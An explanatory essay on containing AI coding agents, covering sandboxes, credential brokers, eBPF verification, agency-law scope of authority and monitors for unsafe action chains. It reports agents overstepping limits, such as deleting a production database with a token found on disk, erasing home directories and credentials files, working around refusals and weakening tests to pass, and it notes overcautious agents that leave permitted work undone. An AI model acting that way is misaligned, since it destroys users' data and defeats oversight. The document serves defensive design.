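If planted instructions lead the agent to print the key or send it elsewhere, only the placeholder leaks. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same arrangement, which it calls a "credential broker". It also warns that a secure store does little to protect a secret if it then copies the secret into the agent's environment, where the agent's code can read it.

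A broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If the agent asks an approved host to delete a customer's data, the proxy attaches the real key as it would for any other request. The key therefore needs narrow permissions, unlike the over-broad token involved in data loss at the software company PocketOS.

Another method is to divide the work into two phases. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex does this on OpenAI's servers. Codex creates a container, copies in the project and runs a setup script written by the developer. The script has internet access and can use secrets, for example to download private packages. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access before the agent starts work.

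The order matters because a fixed script controls the first phase and the model controls the second. By the time the model reads a file with planted instructions, the secrets have been removed and it has no network connection to send out the project's code. Claude Code's cloud service also runs a setup script first, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, but by default its network policy lets the agent connect to a list of approved hosts.

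Sealing the environment doesn't protect every secret. Codex removes only the values that the developer marked as secrets and leaves ordinary environment variables in place for the whole task. A careless setup script could also write a secret to disk, and a malicious package could steal one during setup, when both the secret and the network connection are available. An agent that discovers a missing package during the sealed phase also can't download it.

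### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Developers can build the boundary itself in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they share with the host machine.

| Type | How it separates the agent | Kernel | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The host's kernel restricts chosen processes and their children | Shared with the host | Low |
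| Container (Docker) | The agent gets its own file system, network settings and set of processes | Usually shared with the host | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The agent gets a complete operating system on simulated hardware | Its own | High |

When a sandbox shares the host's kernel, code inside it makes requests directly to the kernel that protects the rest of the machine, and a bug there can let the code escape. Kernels and the sandboxes built on them have had such bugs. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes it over still has to break through the layer that simulates the hardware. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that reduce overhead by leaving out most of what an ordinary one simulates. NVIDIA recommends full virtualization for agents and notes that the overhead is often modest compared with the model's response time.

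Stronger isolation isn't always necessary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* suggests the built-in process sandbox for everyday work with a person present. For runs with no permission prompts, it calls for a boundary around the entire agent, which can be a process sandbox, a container or a virtual machine. How much the boundary covers may therefore matter more than how it is built. Even a virtual machine doesn't protect what the developer shares with it, so an agent that can write to the project folder can ruin the project from inside any of the three.

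### Checking a program before it runs

A sandbox enforces limits while the program runs. Some environments instead check the whole program beforehand and run it only if they can establish that it will obey certain rules on every possible input.

The most widely used example is probably eBPF, a Linux feature that lets people load small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network packets. Faulty code in the kernel can crash the machine or expose its memory, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel accepts it. The verifier reads the instructions without running them and follows both sides of every branch. At each point it tracks which values the program has set, which are pointers to memory, and what range each number could fall in.

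Suppose a program needs to know a packet's type, which is stored in bytes 12 and 13, counting from zero:

| Step in the program | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Get the addresses where the packet starts and ends | The packet could have any length, so no byte is safe to read yet |
| Calculate start + 14 | This address may lie beyond the end |
| Stop if start + 14 is greater than the end | If the program continues, the packet has at least 14 bytes |
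| Read bytes 12 and 13 | Both are within the first 14 bytes, so the read is safe |

Without the comparison in the third step, the verifier would reject the program, even if every packet on that network were long enough. It also rejects programs that might never finish and those that would take it more than a million steps to analyse. Programs may call only the kernel functions permitted for their type, so eBPF has a list of permitted operations as well.

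George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) contributed much to the idea of checking a program's safety before running it. The host publishes a safety policy and calculates from the submitted program a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The program's author must supply a proof of this formula, which the host checks. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is quick and needs only a small piece of software, which fits Anderson's third requirement. The host doesn't have to trust the author, because if someone tampers with the program, either the proof no longer matches or the changed program still obeys the policy.

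An eBPF program doesn't come with a safety proof, so the verifier has to analyze the program to determine whether it is safe. This saves work for programmers but makes the trusted verifier much larger, at more than 20,000 lines of code.

A check like this needs a restricted language, such as the subset of Python accepted by the interpreter in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for agents. It can't handle an agent's ordinary shell scripts. It also guarantees only that a program follows the rules in the policy. For example, the eBPF verifier checks that a packet filter handles memory safely and finishes, so a filter that drops every packet can pass even if no one intended that.

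### Deletions inside the boundary

Sandboxes have the same limitation. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old test results, and the agent also deletes the project's source code. The same process sends the operating system the same kind of request for both deletions, and the files are in the same writable folder. The only difference is what the user wanted, which the operating system has no record of. A narrower boundary helps if the developer knows in advance which folders the task requires, but an agent meant to edit the source code needs permission to change it.

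Willison (2025) quotes a command that Claude Code used to delete most of a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then, by mistake, the user's entire home directory. With Claude Code's sandbox on and the usual settings, the operating system would have blocked the deletion of most of the home directory, but the command would still have deleted the three folders. If the project was stored in the home directory, as projects often are, the rest of it would probably have been deleted too.

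Codex and Zed keep a project's Git history read-only inside their sandboxes, so work saved in earlier commits would survive such a command. As a result, an agent in Zed has to leave the sandbox to make a commit. For folders without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

In July 2026, several users reported that Codex had deleted their files while running GPT-5.6. The investor Matt Shumer lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. He acknowledged using full-access mode, which turns the sandbox off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company had investigated a handful of reports. The deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with both the sandbox and automatic review off.

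Sottiaux described the cause as an honest mistake. The model tried to change HOME, the variable that contains the path of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder, but then deleted the real home directory. A command to delete "$HOME" removes only the temporary folder if the change is in effect, but otherwise it removes the user's home directory. The change could be lost if, for example, the agent runs each command in a new shell, because a change made in one shell doesn't carry over to the next.

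Codex's default sandbox should have blocked most of that deletion, since the home directory normally lies outside the workspace. This is better evidence for sandboxing than the reports themselves, which are few and don't show how many people use each mode. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said this should not happen even without protection, and that it was adding safeguards and steering users towards safer modes. The model may also have contributed, since OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still at a low rate.

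In another complaint that month, about a live database, the developer Bruno Lemos posted a screenshot in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The tests emptied the database's tables. Limits on file access don't protect a database on another machine. A sandbox could have prevented the loss by blocking the connection or withholding the password, but not if the agent needed both for its work.

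## Whether one instruction authorises the next step

A sandbox cannot distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the agent thought of itself, so developers need a rule about what a request authorises. The strictest rule forbids the agent to infer follow-on commands. The agent may carry out the requested operation, but the request does not authorise any step the agent adds because it seems to come next.

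Read literally, this rule would stop almost all useful work, since nobody who asks for a bug fix lists the files to open. How sensible it is depends on which of these inferences it forbids:

| Inference | The agent's reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary means | The task is impossible without this step | Editing a source file to fix a bug |
| Customary next step | People who want this usually want that too | Deleting emails when the user asked only which ones could go |
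| Repair of an obstacle | Something blocks the task, so the agent should clear it | Looking for another password after a login fails |

A necessary means follows from the task itself. A customary next step depends on what people usually want, which may not be what this user wants. A repair depends on a diagnosis, and it often takes the agent into parts of the system that the user never mentioned. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, because an agent that can think of only one way past an obstacle may well treat that way as a necessary means.

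A definition from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, helps to locate the disagreement. Let A be the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. For an action a:

overeager(a) = (a ∉ A) ∧ (a changes something ∨ a reads a sensitive location)

The sign ∨ means "or". The strict rule puts only the actions the prompt names into A, and more lenient rules add some of the inferences in the table.

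*MobileGrail* (2026), which develops a compact safety check for agents that operate phones, lets an agent use what it reads to fill in the missing parameters of a requested operation, but not to start a new one. Suppose a user asks an agent to add the hotel's address to a calendar event. The agent may take the address from a booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to a third party, the agent must not follow it, because forwarding is a new operation. Similarly, a user who tells the agent to do what Ella says has not authorised a transfer to Ella's account. This rule blocks many planted instructions without requiring the agent to ask the user about every detail. It helps much less when the danger lies in the parameter, as in "delete the old one", where the harm depends on which item the agent deletes.

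### Express and implied authority

Lawyers have long faced the same question about human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules and calls the person an agent acts for the "principal". Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it taken. This authority can be express, meaning the principal stated it, or implied, meaning the agent has to infer it. Section 2.02 extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

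Suppose a company tells an employee to book a restaurant for a staff dinner. The employee has express authority to make the booking and implied authority to pay the usual deposit. If the bank declines the company's card, the employee does not gain authority to take out a loan in the company's name, even though a loan would cover the deposit. Under the commentary on section 2.02, serious consequences for the principal are a reason to doubt that the principal authorised an act.

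The law therefore uses a test of reasonableness instead of the strict rule. That test is harder to apply to software. An employee shares much of the employer's context and has a reason to ask when in doubt, because they may be liable for exceeding their authority. An AI agent has no such liability. Courts also judge after the event, with evidence from both sides, while a gate has to allow or block a call before it runs.

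Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, take from agency law the idea that exceeding authority is wrong even if no harm follows. In their example, Emily asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some itself. She checks her mailbox and finds that she has lost nothing important. The agent's shortcut still matters because she had to check, and she will have to check again next time.

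OpenAI and Anthropic have published norms for their models that are closer to the law than to the strict rule. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and relies on the model's judgment where they don't cover a case. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also relies mostly on judgment. Under it, Claude should stay within the scope people have authorised and take special care before destructive actions, when a pause to ask is most likely to be worth the delay. Both documents leave the model to infer what an instruction authorises, so neither constrains a model that infers badly.

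### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 while working in its staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to the provider, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds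 later the production data was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

Reports differ on what the team had asked the agent to do. Crane calls it a routine task and does not say what it was. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* describes a minor issue in staging, and Qu and colleagues describe a migration. According to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the team had asked the agent to fix the credential mismatch itself. If so, the deletion was a bad way to do the assigned task. In Crane's account, the only first-hand one, the agent was trying to fix a problem that stood in the way of some other task. Nobody asked for a deletion in either version, and Railway agrees on this point.

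The agent had been given written rules, and the one it later quoted to Crane forbids destructive commands in Git, the version-control system, unless the user explicitly requests them. The agent wrote that it had broken this rule, but read literally, the rule did not apply, because deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may be wrong, but the rule had a gap typical of lists of forbidden actions, since its author had considered Git but not Railway.

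Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and staff were rebuilding bookings from payment records. Railway then recovered the data. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the recovery and said it took 30 minutes from the time they made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Reports that three months' data was permanently lost are therefore out of date, though PocketOS and its customers still had a weekend of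 emergency work.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation or environment. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

### The argument for asking first

The case for the strict rule has three premises:

- An agent's inferences about what a user wants are fallible, and an attacker can manipulate them.
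- A wrong step can cost more than a question.
- Someone competent will answer the question.

If all three hold, the agent should ask before any step that the instruction does not name. A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let p be the probability that the user does not want the step, L the loss if the agent takes it anyway, r the probability that the person who answers would catch the mistake, and q the cost of asking. A question prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth asking when

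p × r × L > q

If a deletion has a 1% chance of being unwanted and would destroy 200 hours of work, asking a reviewer who catches half of all mistakes saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 hours, or one hour on average, which easily justifies a five-minute interruption. For an edit with the same chance of being unwanted that takes ten minutes to undo, asking saves three seconds on average. The premises therefore support asking about some steps, but not the strict rule of asking about every step. The reviewer is also likely to catch a smaller share of mistakes as the number of questions rises, which further weakens the case for the rule.

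### How often agents exceed a request

The premise about fallible inference is well supported. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of unauthorised actions. For instance, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but not to post there. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. The rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, which was not a significant difference.

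In matched pairs of tasks from the same experiment, agents overstepped less often when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6% of runs) than when the pressure was ordinary (23.5%). Attackers can exploit an agent's inferences, but most agents in these tests overstepped without one. The tasks come from cases that went wrong, so 19.2% is not the rate for everyday work.

One objection is that every instruction is incomplete, so an agent that made no inferences could do nothing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of incompleteness cause trouble. They took 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting stale branches, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in how far a mistake would spread, but the environment and the correct action stayed the same.

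| What the instruction varied | Clearest or mildest version | Vaguest or most serious version |
|---|---|---|
| Target: safe success when the agent acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intended action: safe success when the agent acted | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Reach of a mistake: runs in which the agent acted | 65.5% | 64.0% |

Agents handled vague wording about the action moderately well, but they handled vague wording about its target very badly. Each agent crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. The last row matters most for external constraints. The agents barely responded to L in the inequality above, although L should decide whether they stop. Ji and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so stronger models may do better on all three.

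A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had mixed results in *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents harmless requests that can have risky consequences. When requests conflicted with no rule in the environment, its "all-safe" rate was 96.4% on file operations but only 65.6% on communication. Other tasks contained an explicit restriction that should have overridden the request. In half of GPT-6 Astra's failures on those tasks, it had retrieved the restriction and then violated it.

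Stating the scope in the prompt helps, but it is unclear how much. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 76 scenarios, with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. With another model, GLM-4.6, the paragraph reduced overstepping by 17.1 percentage points on the same scenarios, but by only 2.6 points on a larger set that also varied other features.

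The design of the software around the model may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in at most 4.5% of runs on the models shared across products, while Claude Code reached 27.7%. In *SNARE*, a later benchmark, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order, with OpenHands overstepping most, in 36% of runs on average. They counted any net addition or deletion of files as overstepping and steered the tests towards scenarios where agents had already overstepped. Their overall rate, 19.51% of 10,000 runs, therefore measures how often tests can provoke the behaviour rather than how often users encounter it.

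### What a question costs

Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0%) than in the others (21.6%). The difference remained after adjustment for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area, but it is only an association, since agents may ask on different tasks from those where they overstep. The simulated user was also always available and programmed to refuse every action outside the authorisation. In effect, r was close to 1 and q close to zero, which assumes away the two main objections to the strict rule.

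*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who turn off approvals to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Unnecessary stops also leave legitimate work undone, which benchmarks that reward only caution don't measure. In 56 of the 106 workplace scenarios in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), the agent has authority to proceed, and the benchmark counts how often it wrongly holds back.

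Developers can make it easier for an agent to ask the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software and in 10.5% in a rival product, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex software gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

Developers can also limit the damage from a wrong step, so that agents need to ask about fewer steps. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface that the agent called did not. Railway added the delay there after the PocketOS incident. If an agent now wrongly infers that it may delete something, a person who notices within 48 hours can undo the deletion, even if nobody was watching when the agent acted.

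### Approval by habit

The premise that someone competent will answer is the weakest of the three. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Changes in the same reviewers' behaviour are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which could simply mean that most of the requests are fine.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and in the same projects the approval rate for changes written by humans fell. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which is evidence against the idea that it happened only because agents improved. However, people usually review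 code more carefully than they read permission prompts.

Interviews and surveys suggest that users sometimes approve prompts without reviewing them carefully. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. Some experienced users may instead supervise by interrupting the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works if the user sees the problem coming, so it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

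Even an attentive person may lack the information to answer an approval prompt well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file loss and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, approves whatever the script contains. At PocketOS, a prompt that showed the raw request would have contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". Crane might well have stopped the deletion, but the request did not show that the volume held production data.

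So the strict rule tends to wear out the reviewer it depends on. It is better to ask the reviewer only about steps with a large L, and to show them what will change. The remaining steps need an automated check.

### Permissions that do not carry over

NASA keeps authorisations separate for human operators too. Its *HR-33* requires a crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe. Where losing a function could be hazardous, disabling it must take several independent commands. The rationale also rules out scripts that combine those commands into one operator action with no error checking, because one slip could then disable both the primary system and its backup. An agent that treats one instruction as permission for everything after it acts much like such a script. The PocketOS request also removed the data and the backups in one step, where NASA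 would want separate commands. NASA's requirement concerns essential functions, so it supports separate authorisation for the most dangerous steps but offers little guidance on ordinary ones.

The simplest software version is a single-use grant. A user approves one exact call, such as deleting a particular volume, and the approval expires once the call has run. To delete a second volume, the agent needs another approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent distinguish such one-off approvals from permissions that last for a session or longer. Single-use grants come closest to the strict rule and share its main drawback, which is that they produce many prompts.

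Developers can instead tie permissions to a task. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, sets out a design that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published in 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone defines a template for a type of task. A template for checking accounts might allow the agent to read three tables and post to one channel.
2. When a task starts, the software works out a ceiling: whatever the template, the user's own authority and the agent service's authority all allow, within the policies of the data's owners.
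3. The software issues a credential that expires no later than the task.
4. Before each action, the software fixes the complete request, including its arguments, checks it against the ceiling and then runs exactly that request.
5. Certain events, such as reading protected data, lower the ceiling. Nothing can raise it except a newly authorised task.

The ceiling on an agent's authority never grows as the agent acts. If Kₜ is the ceiling after t actions, then Kₜ₊₁ ⊆ Kₜ. Authority for one action does not carry over to the next, so a successful read does not give the agent permission to write.

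The software checks every action, but it allows a follow-on action within the ceiling without asking the user again. The person who wrote the template decides what authority an instruction implies, so the agent doesn't have to judge this in the middle of a task. That person has more time and is not exposed to the text the agent reads. Silverlock also reserves human approval for exceptional decisions, to avoid people approving requests without thinking. The approach suits a nightly job with known steps much better than open-ended programming, where nobody can say in advance which files or services a task will need.

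A task-scoped credential for staging would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent found a more powerful token on the disk. The design would have stopped the request only if all traffic to Railway had to pass through the check and the template did not include deleting volumes. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents try alternative paths after a refusal, as though it were another problem to fix. Its participants also saw agents do more than asked while staying within their permissions, which no limit on permissions prevents.

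Some implied authority is simple enough to write as code. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents on side effects, accepts only one unrequested change across email, calendars and support tickets. An agent may mark an email as read if it also replied to, forwarded, archived, deleted or moved that email. Every change to a calendar or a ticket needs explicit authority. A gate could use the same rules, though developers would have to extend them for each new tool.

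### Two ordinary instructions

"Fix the failing test" shows which inferences a workable rule has to allow. Here is one reasonable way to treat the steps that an agent might consider:

| Step | Inference | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test and read the code it covers | Necessary means | Allow |
| Edit that code | Necessary means | Allow, since the user can reverse it |
| Commit the fix and publish it to the team | Customary next step | Ask, unless the user has granted it beforehand |
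| Install a missing package | Repair | Allow inside a sandbox, otherwise ask |
| Empty a shared database so that the test starts clean | Repair | Block until someone authorises it explicitly |

The treatment in each row of the table depends on the kind of inference and how easily someone could undo the step. A gate can enforce most of it without interpreting the user's words. The strict rule would require the agent to ask a question in every row, including the first, and a rule that allowed every repair would let it empty the database.

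It is harder to decide whether the instruction authorises editing the test itself. The instruction names the test, and sometimes the test is wrong, so changing it is the proper fix. But an agent can also make a test pass by weakening it until it checks nothing, and both edits use the same tool on the same file. A gate could flag any change to a test and show it to the user, which requires only one question and lets the user judge the relevant lines.

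A rule against inferring new operations works less well for "Clean up unused resources". The user asked for deletion, so no deletion is a follow-on action and the rule permits all of them. The danger is in the parameter, because the agent has to decide which resources count as unused. Agents handled this kind of vagueness worst in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two junk files, a readme, some notes and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. Three of the four products tested destroyed the credentials.

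For a request like this, the agent should first list what it proposes to delete, with each item's owner and date of last use, and the user's approval should cover only that list. This is a small case of approving a plan in advance. A gate can then check that no running machine uses any item on the list. A file like `.env.old` might still pass this check, because someone may need a backup later even if nothing uses it now. Moving such files to a holding folder for a few weeks would protect them better than asking the user another question.

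## How permitted steps combine into an unsafe sequence

A user can approve each deletion separately and still lose a file they meant to keep. Suppose an agent manages a company's file storage. On Monday it compresses a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space. On Wednesday it deletes the original, because the archive contains the same text. On Friday it deletes old ZIP files, most of which are forgotten downloads. The company has now lost its patent application, although each step looked reasonable at the time.

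The example comes from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), where someone causes the loss on purpose. Li and colleagues found that when each step looked harmless by itself, harmful sequences usually succeeded against the leading agents of the time.

An unsafe chain is a sequence of actions that breaks a safety rule even though each step is permitted on its own. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines it in much the same way, using a function safe(aₜ | contextₜ) that returns "true" if the action aₜ is safe in its immediate context. In an unsafe chain, the function returns "true" at every step t, but the whole trace violates the rule.

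Whether a sequence counts as an unsafe chain therefore depends on how much the single-step check covers. A check that looked for another copy before each deletion would have stopped Friday's cleanup without any memory of Monday or Wednesday, because the disk shows how many copies are left. Other actions leave no trace on the disk. Reading a confidential file doesn't change it, for example, so a gate that inspects only the files can't tell that the contents are now in the agent's prompt. To enforce a rule about what the agent has read, the gate has to keep its own record.

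### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering, lost a production database through an accidental chain. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers, networks and databases. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages. As Tom's Hardware tells it, the loss took four steps:

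1. Grigorev decided to run a second website on the same cloud setup as DataTalks.Club. Claude Code advised against this, but he did not want the cost and trouble of two setups.
2. The state file was missing, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems, and the agent created duplicates of them.
3. The old state file went back into place.
4. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command. The file now listed the live systems, so the command removed the websites, the database and its snapshots.

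Restoring a lost state file is normally a good idea, and "destroy" is a reasonable command for removing duplicates. If the agent had run "destroy" before restoring the file, it would probably have removed only the duplicates. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions".

Amazon's support staff helped restore the data about a day later. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the confusion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting it both make and execute the changes.

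### Four kinds of chain

Most unsafe chains fall into four groups, which differ in what a gate has to remember to stop them:

| Kind of chain | Example | What the gate has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Paying a refund before verifying the customer's identity | Which required steps have happened |
| Accumulation past a limit | Several small transfers that together exceed a daily cap | A running total |
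| Data reaching the wrong place | Reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside the company | What the agent has read |
| Destruction of the last copy | Compressing a document, deleting the original and clearing the archives | Where the remaining copies are |

The groups overlap. Grigorev's loss, for example, involved both a wrong order and the destruction of backups. NASA requires software to reject hazardous commands received out of sequence, which guards against wrong order, and a spending limit on a bank card guards against accumulation.

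*SafetyDrift* offers some evidence on how chains arise in ordinary work. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 traces. In each run, they tracked the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. A set of rules converted this record into one of five risk levels, the highest of which was a violation. For example, a run had an elevated risk once the agent accessed credentials, and it became a violation if the agent then made an irreversible network request.

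Violation rates differed sharply by type of task. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 on data handling, 4 of 90 on system administration and 2 of 67 on debugging. The tasks contained deliberate opportunities to go wrong, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. The labels also depended on which tools and files the agent used, so an email counted as a violation even if the agent had removed the private details first. The pattern is still plausible, since communication tasks require an agent to send things out and debugging usually doesn't.

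Dhodapkar and Pishori then compared ways of detecting the violations in 72 traces that they had set aside:

| Monitor | Violating traces detected | Safe traces flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same model, also shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| A monitor using the three-part record | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The third monitor uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate how likely a run with the current record is to reach a violation within a few steps. It had an advantage because the labels it had to predict came from the same three-part record. The judge with three actions did poorly. A short window misses a file that the agent read ten steps ago, whereas an entry such as "has accessed credentials" stays in the record for the whole run.

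*SafetyDrift* also states that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from its risk model, in which accumulated exposure never falls and each level of exposure has some chance of leading to a violation, so a run that never ended would eventually reach one. But real runs do end, and 171 of the 357 ended safely.

In scientific work, *SciTrace* (2026) looked at runs in which a monitor had approved every call but a language model judged the run as a whole unsafe. A check on the whole trace caught 78.8% of them.

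### Why a list of bad sequences fails

It is hard for a developer to list and block every dangerous sequence because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length. With 20 tools, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible sequences of length five and about 10 trillion of length ten. A coding agent's run can be far longer than ten steps.

Even a complete list of unsafe sequences of tool names would be inadequate, because safety also depends on what each call acts on. For example, "compress, delete, delete" is harmless if the last call deletes someone's old downloads. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the full trace of calls, arguments, returned results and intermediate state as what needs protecting. An unsafe sequence can also fail to match an exact list by accident, because an agent that lists a folder between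 two steps has produced a different sequence.

A rule about the trace avoids this problem. Suppose one of the 20 tools reads files and another sends messages. The rule "never send after reading" excludes 72,296 of the 3.2 million five-step sequences. To enforce it, a gate needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has read a file. One bit is enough for sequences of any length, whatever harmless steps come between the read and the send.

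### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Not every rule about a trace can become a gate. The ones that can have a recognisable moment at which things go wrong.

Let P be the set of acceptable traces, including ones that never end. A bad prefix is a finite beginning u such that u followed by y is outside P for every possible continuation y. Once a run has reached a bad prefix, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix:

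x ∉ P ⇒ for some n, x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y

The sequence "read, list, send" is a bad prefix for the rule "never send after reading", because no later step can take back the message. For "verify identity before any refund", the bad prefix ends with the first unverified refund. For "keep at least one copy of every document", it ends when the agent deletes a document's last copy, provided nothing can restore it.

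The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" has no bad prefixes. Even if a thousand unrelated steps follow a payment, the next step could still confirm it. A run breaks the rule only if the confirmation never comes, and no finite part of the run can establish that.

This meaning of "safety" excludes some rules that count as safety in the everyday sense, such as a hospital's rule that "every alarm eventually gets an answer." It also includes rules that have nothing to do with danger, such as "never book a meeting on a Tuesday."

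### Schneider's result on execution monitors

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Anderson's reference monitor and ordinary firewalls work this way.

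The monitor has to judge each run by itself because it has no other runs to compare it with. It must reject a run that begins unacceptably, even if later steps could correct it, because the program may stop at any moment. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

Schneider described the monitor itself as a security automaton, a machine that keeps a current state and updates it with each step. For a policy that forbids sending after a file read, it needs two states:

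| Current state | Proposed step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Anything except a read | Allow, and stay in this state |
| No file read | Read a file | Allow, and change to "file read" |
| File read | Anything except a send | Allow, and stay in this state |
| File read | Send a message | Stop the program |

This rule is stricter than most people want. The aim is usually to keep the file's contents from leaking, and a message leaks the file if it would have been different had the contents been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, but the monitor sees only one. It can therefore prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks harmless messages, such as an email sent after the agent has read the canteen menu.

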